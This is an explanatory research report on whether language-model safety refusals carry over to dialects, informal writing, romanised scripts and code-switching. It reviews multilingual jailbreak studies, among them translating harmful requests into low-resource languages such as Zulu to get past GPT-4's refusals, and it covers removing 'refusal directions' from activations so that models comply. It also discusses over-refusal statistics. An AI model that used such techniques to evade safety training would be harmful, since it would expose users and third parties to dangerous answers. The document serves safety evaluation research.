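# Whether AI safety training carries over to dialects, informal writing and mixed scripts

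## Language varieties, safety training and how transfer is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to requests. Before release, developers usually give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse or redirect harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. Most of the training examples use standard written language, mainly English. Many users instead write in a regional dialect, in the abbreviated style of text messages, in Roman letters for a language that has its own script, or in two languages at once. Researchers can test whether refusals carry over by sending a model the same request in two forms and comparing the answers. This test is easy to get wrong because a model's failure to understand a dialect can look like a safe refusal.

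### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge, varied body of text. The pretrained model can often follow slang, dialects and dozens of languages, but it does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers use two further steps to train it to refuse.

The earlier step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model prompts together with the answers it ought to give, and some of these are harmful prompts with a refusal as the answer. Training then lowers the loss

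loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer, and p is the probability the model gives to that token. In plain terms, the written refusal becomes more likely after that prompt. Few examples are necessary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusal, cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then answered some 95% of toxic prompts safely. But x is the whole prompt, with its spelling, grammar and script, and nothing in the loss marks the harmful content as the part that matters. If every harmful prompt in the data is in tidy standard English, a model that refuses harmful requests and a model that refuses harmful requests only in tidy standard English can reach the same loss.

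In preference training, the next step, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a reward model to score the better answer higher, then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes how the safety pairs are built. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected answer is unsafe. For a harmless prompt, the rejected answer is a needless refusal, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The prompts come from the same datasets as in the supervised step, so a dialect missing from that step is missing here too. A reward model that scores dialect and standard text differently would add further bias.

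Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications and noted that most safety data centre on English or Chinese. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. About half of the English-only safety papers did not name the language they studied.

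The range within English is narrow too. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public post-training datasets for words and spellings that differ between American and British English. The American form made up 76% of all matches and 87% of those in safety-preference data, the highest share of any category. The audit covers only these two standard varieties, not dialects. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, ran automatic dialect recognisers over two open preference datasets and flagged 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts. Those figures are probably too high, because a panel confirmed only 3 of 18 chatbot requests that the recognisers had flagged.

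Dialect data are scarce partly because people write less in dialect, at least in the places training text comes from. In *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, Zaghouani (2026) points out that formal varieties dominate written corpora for Arabic and similar cases. Dialects also often have no agreed spelling, so software tends to treat their variation as error. Safety data are harder still to produce because a well-aligned model will often refuse to translate or paraphrase a harmful prompt, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) observe in *How I Aligned Your Model*. This blocks the easiest way to produce more versions of the prompt.

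### The narrow-coverage hypothesis

The idea that this imbalance should cause trouble goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which offered two explanations for why safety-trained models still comply with some requests they should refuse. One was "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When the model can understand an input that lies outside the safety data, it will respond as it learned to in general, without refusing.

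The hypothesis predicts the most trouble with dialects that a model understands but that its safety training has not adequately covered. A model that cannot read a dialect at all cannot give a harmful answer in it, while one that reads the dialect well and was also safety-trained on it should refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since scaling up may widen the gap between comprehension and safety coverage unless safety training broadens too.

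Their evidence came mainly from artificial encodings of text, and a dialect is much closer to the standard than any of those. Refusals may well carry over to a different verb ending and still fail on an encoding. Recent results on whole languages are mixed. Neuwinger and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to several open models in English and in translation. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English requests and to 13.7% of the translated ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but Llama 3.3 70B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Narrow coverage is therefore a hypothesis to test model by model, and dialect is a harder case for it than translation.

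### Dialect, register, script and mixing

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral term for any form of a language, standard or not. A dialect is a variety tied to a region or a social group. In this sense a standard is also a dialect, set apart mostly by institutional support. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, describes standard dialects as the ones that governments and schools favour. Non-standard dialects also have rules. A register is a variety tied to a situation, such as a news report or a text message, and the same person uses several in a day.

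In some communities the two notions overlap. The linguist Charles Ferguson introduced the term diglossia in 1959 for a community's stable use of one variety (the "high" variety) for formal writing and another (the "low" variety) for everyday speech. *Digital diglossia* (Al Hussen and Shormani, 2025) summarises the account. Children learn the low variety at home and the high variety, which has more prestige, at school. Ferguson's four cases were Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. Joshua Fishman later extended the term to communities in which two separate languages fill the two roles. More recent work uses a continuum with intermediate forms instead of a strict division. In Arab countries, the high variety is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and the low varieties are the regional dialects.

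Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one message or sentence. Romanisation means writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. Romanised Arabic, which is common in online chat, is called Arabizi. Here is one harmless request in several of these forms.

| Form | Request | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | How do I make tea? My sister drinks it all the time. | (starting point) |
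| Casual English | hey how do i make tea?? my sister drinks it all the time lol | register |
| African American English (AAE) | How do I make tea? My sister be drinking it all the time. | dialect grammar |
| Modern Standard Arabic | كيف أُعِدّ الشاي؟ أختي تشربه دائمًا. | language |
| Egyptian Arabic | أعمل الشاي إزاي؟ أختي بتشربه دايمًا. | dialect and register, compared with MSA |
| Romanised Egyptian Arabic | a3mel el shay ezzay? okhti beteshrabo dayman | script, compared with the row above |
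| Egyptian Arabic mixed with English | a3mel el shay ezzay? My sister drinks it all the time. | code-switching, compared with the row above |

The casual English version does not change the grammar. The AAE version changes only one verb phrase, to "be drinking", which marks a habit and is not an error. Going from MSA to Egyptian Arabic swaps the verb, replaces the question word and moves it to the end. It also makes the request less formal, because in a diglossic community the choice of variety sets the register. Romanisation keeps every Egyptian word but replaces every character (the 3 stands for a consonant that Latin letters lack), so the model receives a different string of tokens. An experimenter who compared only the MSA row with the last one would have changed dialect, register and script and mixed in a second language, and could not tell which change affected the result.

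### Refused, harmful or not understood

Three rates do most of the work in this literature:

- refusal rate = refused requests ÷ all requests
- attack success rate (ASR) = harmful requests that get an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful requests
- over-refusal = harmless requests that the model refuses ÷ all harmless requests

The term "attack success rate" comes from security testing, but it also covers harmful questions from people who are writing in their home dialect and not trying to get around safety training. These questions count the same way as deliberate attacks. The judge is the person, rule or other model that determines whether an answer is unsafe.

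ASR on its own rewards a model that refuses everything, hence the need for over-refusal beside it. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. (Some of that may be the fault of the prompts. Human raters agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless in just 65% of cases.)

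A model can also have a low ASR because it does not understand the requests, and for dialects this is the more worrying cause. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged the answers, and the comprehension rate is the share that showed any understanding of the request. The model Qwen3 32B had an ASR of 0.01 in Yoruba, against 0.13 in English, but its refusal rate in Yoruba was also only 0.01 and its comprehension rate was 0.08. It rarely refused the Yoruba requests and mostly failed to understand them. With 120 scored answers for each model and language, those rates amount to one harmful answer and roughly ten that showed understanding, far too few to say how safe the model would be if it knew Yoruba better.

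An evaluator therefore has to sort answers to harmful requests into at least three groups: refused (including safe redirection), harmful, or not understood. Wei and colleagues used a rough version of this sorting, with "unclear" as the third label. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows that sorting answers only into harmful and non-harmful can hide large differences between languages. Among the non-harmful answers of four smaller models, genuine refusals made up 70.1% in English and between 23.3% and 60.8% in six other languages, while failures to produce a usable answer made up 23.8% in English and between 37.5% and 71.2% in the others. *AfriGuard* (2026) also distinguishes appropriate refusal from "incidental non-assistance" that comes from poor answers. The distinction matters because this accidental safety may disappear once the next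 model learns the language properly.

Comprehension is also hard to score, because a bare refusal gives little sign of whether the model understood the request or merely reacted to an alarming word. Anyanwu and colleagues report a comprehension rate of 0.50 and a refusal rate of 0.47 for GPT-4o Mini in English, but the model probably understood more than half of the English prompts. Some annotators may not have counted short refusals as evidence of understanding. Harmless questions in the same variety are a better test of comprehension.

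### Paired prompts and the McNemar test

Researchers use paired prompts, which put the same request in two or more varieties, to keep the content fixed. If they instead compared rates between real dialect messages and real standard ones, the two samples would differ in what people were asking as well as in how they worded it, because people choose a variety partly by subject. In 10,000 Arabic posts that Al Hussen and Shormani labelled, topic was associated with the choice between standard and colloquial Arabic on both platforms they studied, more strongly on Facebook than on X.

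Pairs also call for a different statistical test. Suppose 200 harmful requests produce 20 unsafe answers in the standard variety and 28 in dialect, so ASR rises from 10% to 14%. Whether that rise is statistically significant depends on how many requests got a safe answer in one variety and an unsafe answer in the other, which the two totals don't show.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in both varieties | 20 | 10 |
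| Unsafe only in dialect (changed for the worse) | 8 | 18 |
| Unsafe only in the standard (changed for the better) | 0 | 10 |
| Safe in both varieties | 172 | 162 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | about 0.008 | about 0.18 |

Both cases have the same totals. The McNemar test ignores every request whose outcome stayed the same, because, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) explains for its own refusal data, such pairs carry no information about the difference between conditions. What remains is a coin-tossing problem. If dialect made no difference, a request that changed would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse. With n changed requests, of which the larger group has m, the p-value is the chance of a split at least that lopsided in either direction:

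p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

The value of p is capped at 1, which matters when the split is even. C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. In case A all 8 changes go one way, so p = 2 ÷ 2⁸ = 0.0078, and chance is a poor explanation. In case B the split is 18 to 10, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

An ordinary unpaired test, which treats the two proportions as independent, would give p of about 0.22 in both cases and miss the effect in case A. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset with the same paired structure, describes the unpaired test as invalid and less powerful for such data. It also recommends the exact formula over the usual chi-squared approximation when few items change. Few items usually change in safety tests because models refuse most requests in every variety.

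The p-value does not measure the size of the effect, which is four percentage points in both cases. Models often answer with some randomness, so sending the same prompt twice will also produce a few changes in each direction, and many of the 28 changes in case B could be due to this randomness. Studies that test several models in several varieties run many comparisons, and some will have p-values below 0.05 by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

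### What else changes along with the variety

Pairing holds the content constant only if both versions ask for the same thing. A poor translation can weaken or garble a harmful request, and then, as Neuwinger and colleagues put it, the evaluation measures translation quality rather than safety. One check is to compare the two texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yang did this for English dialects. Sentences that a rule-based program had converted into dialect scored above 0.98 in similarity to their originals, AAE tweets scored 0.92 against standard English rewrites by people, and unrelated documents scored about 0.41. These scores suggest that the conversions and rewrites avoided gross errors, but a high score does not prove that a speaker would ever write the sentence, or that a harmful request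 has kept its force.

Automatic checks of intent can also go wrong. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of English requests into Chinese or Spanish and had a model check that each version kept its original intent. The checker also rejected 24 unaltered English prompts. Their pilot shows how easily a side effect of translation can be mistaken for a finding. Among 53 requests where one version contained more translated text than the other, 8 were unsafe only in the version with more translated text and 1 only in the version with less (p = 0.039). Among 38 other requests with equal amounts of translated text, the split was 3 to 3. The two groups contained different requests, and the pattern depended partly on how the researchers combined repeated answers, so the amount of translation is only a possible cause.

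The judge may be less accurate in one variety than in the other. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests in both the standard and a dialect, and the judge catches 90% of them in the standard but 60% in the dialect. Measured ASR will then be 18% and 12%, and the dialect will look safer. A judge that mistakes dialect for hostility will instead make the dialect look less safe. Anyanwu and colleagues avoided automatic judges, which they considered unreliable in Yoruba and Pidgin, and used two native speakers per language, with a third person to settle disagreements. Where that is too expensive, a simpler check is available. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends, for fine-tuned models, scoring the answers to harmless prompts with the same guard model, the separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. The same can be done for dialect. If the guard flags more of the harmless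 answers in one variety, its errors probably explain some of the difference on harmful requests. This check matters more for ASR than for the refusal rate, since Zhou and colleagues found, in an audit of 185 answers, that automatic judges agreed with people more closely about refusals than about unsafe compliance.

Framing is the confound most likely to go unnoticed. Someone who rewrites a formal request in casual style will often add a greeting, a reason or some background, as people do when they chat. "How do I make tea?" becomes "hey making tea for my gran, how do i do it", which adds a purpose. If the request is harmful, the added purpose alone might change the model's answer. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tests framing as a separate factor, using 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the victim is described as an intimate partner or someone else. A study of casual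 style can also separate out framing by using four versions of each request, formal and casual, each with and without the stated purpose.

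## The same request in different languages

Translation changes a request far more than dialect does, since it replaces nearly every word and often the script. Results across languages therefore give a baseline for the smaller changes between varieties of one language. But a model that refuses as reliably in Swahili as in English may have had safety training in Swahili, or it may have learned to refuse harmful content regardless of wording. Only the second explanation would help with a dialect missing from the training data.

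### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English, and had people label each answer as harmful, refused or unclear. The last column below was calculated for this report from their figures and excludes the unclear answers.

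| Language | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) | Harmful, as % of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 3.7 | 93.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it got a harmful answer in any of four low-resource languages (languages with little digital text), so it describes an attacker who tries one language after another. Requests in Zulu alone succeeded 53% of the time. Attacks succeeded less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but that doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 was safer in Hmong, because it refused far fewer requests in that language. In many of the unclear cases, it only identified the language or translated the request into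 English.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used human translators instead. Their dataset, MultiJail, has 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. When they sent these as plain requests, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% in English and to an average of 14.92% in three low-resource languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.95% and 10.16%. Much of ChatGPT's low-resource average comes from Bengali, which had a rate of 28.25%. The amount of available text is only a rough guide to safety, since the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged about 8.3%, below the 11.3% for Arabic, Korean and Thai, which have more text online.

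Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and got nearly the same result, 13.3% with machine translation and 12.7% with human translation. The prompts differed, so the closeness is partly luck, but machine translation evidently did not cause the effect.

*All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced a third dataset from that year, XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the four models tested were least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues reprints the harmlessness scores, which fell from 99.0 in English to 62.6 in Bengali for ChatGPT and from 94.0 to 18.4 for the open model Vicuna. The survey also points out that a model with a higher average can score lower in its worst language. ChatGPT averaged 85.6 across languages against 82.2 for Google's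 PaLM-2, but its lowest score was 62.6 against PaLM-2's 70.1.

Most of the developers' own reports in the survey did not mention multilingual safety work at all, which was a bigger gap than their use of averages. Yong and colleagues credit Meta, Cohere and OpenAI with such work but consider it limited in scope. Their count of these reports covers whole languages and does not list dialects separately.

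### Newer models

By 2025 some closed models had almost no gap between languages on plain requests, while open models still had a large one. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on 200 harmful requests in ten languages. These are the percentages of unsafe answers in five of the languages.

| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
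|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 15.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

Half a percentage point is one answer, so Claude Sonnet 4 gave between 3 and 12 unsafe answers per language, and English was among its least safe languages. The results for the two Qwen models are harder to interpret. The larger model was much safer than the smaller one in Bengali but gave more than twice as many unsafe answers in Swahili. Perhaps the smaller model knew too little Swahili to produce a harmful answer. This is hard to tell, because Atil and colleagues reported only unsafe answers and did not analyse unusable ones separately. They also had no Swahili speaker to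 check the automatic judge.

The same split between models appears in *AfriGuard*, which compares ten African languages with English versions of the same prompts. A judge model scored how well each answer handled safety and risk, across both harmful and harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family as Luna and may favour its style, but that could hardly explain why Gemma and Llama each scored lower in the African languages than in English.

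### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests in Swahili. The model may refuse poorly in every language or only in Swahili, the requests may be unusually difficult, or a few may have changed meaning in translation. A raw ASR does not separate these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does so with item response theory, a family of statistical models best known from school testing. In these models, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Both are latent variables, meaning they can't be observed directly. Here the pupil is a language model, the question is a harmful request, and a correct answer is a safe one.

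The researchers took 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small or older ones. They ran each at up to four settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations, and sent every MultiJail prompt ten times to each configuration in all ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million answers. The probability that configuration j answers request i safely in language L is then

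P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's ability and the second is the difficulty of the request.

| Term | Meaning | Pattern that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's general safety | it does well or badly on most requests in every language |
| δ | the model's own shift in one language | it does worse in Swahili than other models of similar safety |
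| β | the request's difficulty in English | many models fail on it in English |
| γ | the language's shared difficulty | most models do worse on most requests in Swahili |
| τ | extra difficulty of one request in one language | many models fail on this request in Swahili but not in English |
| α | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | slightly safer models get much better results on it |

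Suppose, using invented values, that α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0. In English the other terms are zero by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In a second language with δ = −0.5 and γ = 0.3, it falls to σ(1.2), or 77%. If this request also has τ = 1.2 in that language, the chance drops to σ(0), or 50%. A model with δ = −2 and no other language effect would also have a 50% chance. To distinguish the two cases, we need to see how the same model handles other requests and how other models handle this one.

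Even then, the data do not determine every term. Adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from τ for every Swahili request leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore hold τ close to zero for 40 anchors, which are requests that seem equally difficult in every language once the general language effect is removed. To find the anchors, they discard requests that nearly always or nearly never get a safe answer, then take the remaining requests with the smallest measured differences between English and the other languages. They also use a "horseshoe prior", a starting assumption that most values of τ are close to zero and a few are large.

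Choosing the anchors is somewhat circular, because the researchers have to judge which requests are equally difficult before they have a common scale for difficulty. They tested the method on simulated data in which half the requests had a real language gap. With a realistic mix of gaps in both directions, 27% of the chosen anchors were bad, compared with 50% for a random choice. When every gap went the same way, 60% were bad, which is worse than chance. The method's results therefore depend on translation making some requests harder and others easier.

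Zhang and colleagues do not divide the raw ASR into a percentage for each cause, because the terms combine nonlinearly. They do report that language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, the gap for a single request in a single language. Most of the variation therefore belongs to particular pairings of request and language. Translation quality explains about 1%. The length of the translated prompt in tokens, compared with the English one, has almost no correlation with τ (0.011), which is some evidence against the idea that awkward tokenisation drives these gaps.

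Bad translations still matter in individual cases. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable or serious problems in 11%, although Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97%. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme τ. One changed a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Models answered the altered question more readily, which counted as a safety failure in the new language. The native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, in 12 of them. A few prompts like these could easily account for the result of a small experiment.

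The τ terms also improve prediction, but only for languages already in the data. One measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the results, the AUC was 0.94 with τ and 0.89 without it. When they hid a whole language, it was 0.875 either way, because results from the other nine languages don't show which requests will cause problems in the tenth. The same limit would apply if L stood for a dialect. Earlier results would help predict which models are safer overall, but not which requests models would stop refusing in the new dialect.

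Surprisingly, English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so a fairer count is 6 of the 16 models. Grok accounts for most of the effect, with an ASR of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali across its configurations. All the DeepSeek configurations were also least safe in English, but their overall ASR is about 3%, so the differences are small. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with eight GPT configurations in place of eight Grok ones. Nobody has explained why these models are least safe in English. These results, and the fall that Neuwinger and colleagues found for Llama 3.3, show that models are not always safest in English.

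The researchers also checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it had not understood the requests. A second model classed 2.2% of its answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali as failures to understand, with the highest share in Javanese (about 4%). Excluding these answers changed each ASR by less than one percentage point. But the check counted every refusal as understanding, so it would miss refusals triggered by one alarming word in a request the model had otherwise not understood. Models also answered less consistently in the low-resource languages, often safely on one try and unsafely on the next, so a single answer per prompt is a poor measure of safety in those languages.

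### When incapacity looks like safety

Small open models can have much more trouble with a language than Grok did. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B in Hausa, a major West African language, using 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Google's Gemini as the judge. Before any extra training, the model had a reported refusal rate of 100%, but Gemini rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in quality and only 0.4% as high. The paper describes the model as unhelpful on harmless prompts 74.4% of the time, but that score counts a partial answer as half a helpful one, and outright false refusals made up only 9.6%.

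The word "refusal" is misleading here because Gemini labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted every answer labelled safe as a refusal. None of the paper's sample answers from the untrained model is a refusal. When asked about stealing from a particular shop, for example, the model gave a garbled description of the shop. It probably had not understood the request.

Extra training on 10,000 Hausa examples made the answers more fluent. Supervised fine-tuning raised the quality score for answers to harmful prompts from 0.02 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model then refused 24.5% of harmless prompts. A further round of preference training cut these false refusals to 11%, and the researchers conclude that this round made refusals more precise. But the quality score also fell back to 0.04, and the sample answers are again garbled text with no refusal. The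 model may simply have returned to its earlier behaviour and refused less often overall. The reported refusal rate stayed at 100% throughout, so none of these changes could show up in it.

A different scoring rule can make the same inability to answer coherently look like harmful compliance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 572 harmful requests in Yoruba and reported that it complied with 74% of them. They translated its answers into English and used the guard model WildGuard to classify each as a refusal or not. A garbled answer is not a refusal, so WildGuard could count it as compliance, while Gemini would call it safe. The two studies used different languages, Hausa and Yoruba, and the model may really be more dangerous in one of them. But the 100% refusal rate in one study and the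 74% compliance rate in the other could both come largely from nonsensical text. The Yoruba results that Anyanwu and colleagues reported for a related model, Qwen3 32B, also suggest that it did not understand the requests.

This problem may be common, judging by the language scores in *AfriGuard*. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 out of 100 for the quality of its English but 8.4 for the African languages, and even Gemma 4 31B scored only 46.8 for the African languages. After the researchers fine-tuned two smaller models on suitable answers, the models began to refuse or redirect properly instead of failing to help by accident.

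### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look for refusal in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. The usual method takes four steps:

1. Collect a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones.
2. Record the activations at a fixed point near the end of each prompt, just before the answer begins.
3. Average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other: r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).
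4. Repeat this at different layers, and keep the r whose removal from the activations reduces refusals the most.

The result is called a refusal direction. If the activations for a new prompt point strongly along it, the model will probably refuse.

Wang and colleagues extracted refusal directions from machine-translated prompts in several of their 14 languages. Removing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language, including those written in other scripts. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on behaviour. It suggests that the models use one refusal mechanism for many languages.

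Even if the mechanism is shared, refusals still fail in some languages. The researchers found that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart in English than in many other languages. The model can refuse in those languages, but a harmful prompt does not push its activations far enough towards refusal.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found an extreme version of this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of it lay along the English refusal direction:

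retained signal = (r_English · r_language) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Here · is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. A value of 100% means harmful prompts shift the activations as far towards refusal as they do in English, and a negative value means they shift them away from refusal. In the three models with published scores, the retained signal was about 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% in every other case, with several negative values.

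The paper presents this as evidence against a universal representation of harm, but the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before extracting a direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful prompts that a model was unlikely to refuse, so their result applies to requests that the model recognises as ones to refuse. Oppong and colleagues averaged over all harmful prompts, including those that the model failed to recognise or could not read. Both results would follow if the languages share a mechanism that many prompts never trigger. The African-language study is also only correlational, and it covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whose output in these languages was often repetitive or corrupted. Some of the signal is probably missing because the models did not understand the prompts. Poor comprehension cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral complied with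 at least one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

More recent work complicates the idea of a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime, declining a task the model cannot do and asking for missing information. The directions differed considerably, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

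Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still turned down about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible ones. This could matter for dialects, because asking what a message means is different from declining to help, even if an automatic judge groups the two together. The activations might help to distinguish them.

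Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces helpfulness on harmless questions that sound risky. They compared four large open models with versions from which they had removed a refusal direction. They defined the loss of helpfulness in a language as the share of questions on which a judge model found the altered version's answer more helpful. In most cases the loss was greater in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, and many of these languages also gained less protection from safety training. Qwen3 32B had a small loss in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there. On two of the three question sets, differences in refusal rates explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models answered, but with less detail and less practical information, which over-refusal rates don't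 measure.

None of these studies of refusal directions compares a dialect with its standard form. Oppong and colleagues made the closest comparison, within each African language. Native speakers rewrote literal translations of harmful prompts in more natural, local wording, and the directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. This is limited evidence about dialects because the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless prompts from both versions, which by itself makes the two directions more alike. The rewriting also changed cultural references along with the wording. A proper dialect test would keep the content fixed and use harmless prompts in both the dialect and the standard, so that each variety had its own baseline.

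## How well models understand dialects in harmless tasks

Harmless tasks help show how well a model understands a dialect. A maths problem or a question about a passage has a correct answer, and a model that misunderstands the wording will often miss it. How much such a test shows depends on where its dialect text comes from.

### Rules, collections and rewriting by speakers

The easiest way to produce dialect text is to apply grammar rules to standard text. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides 189 such rules covering 50 dialects of English. One rule turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English". The rules are based on eWAVE, a database where linguists record each variety's grammatical features and how common they are. The program always applies a feature that the dialect requires, but applies a rare one only 30% of the time. Speakers checked 92 of the rules and found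 each one right in more than 81% of cases. But errors add up over a whole question, and speakers found only 66.1% of the converted Indian English questions fully correct.

The researchers tested older language models that need separate training for each task. One of them, RoBERTa, scored 81.8 out of 100 on questions about a passage in standard American English. Its score was almost the same in Chicano English (81.5) but fell to 76.1 in Indian English and 68.8 in Singapore English. The rules do not change vocabulary, so these differences reflect grammar alone.

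Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, gathered existing datasets instead, covering 281 varieties of many languages and ten tasks. They measured the dialect gap as

gap = (score in the standard − score in the variety) ÷ score in the standard

For models trained only on English examples of a task, the gap averaged 12.5% in sorting texts by topic and 6.7% in labelling parts of speech. The datasets differ in size, quality and subject, so some of each gap may not be due to dialect. Dividing by the standard variety's score can also produce absurd results. In a test of recognising names, the gap for the Sorbian languages was −1,163%, which is possible only if the model did very badly in the variety chosen as the standard. Most of the results come from two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, and are weak evidence about current chatbots.

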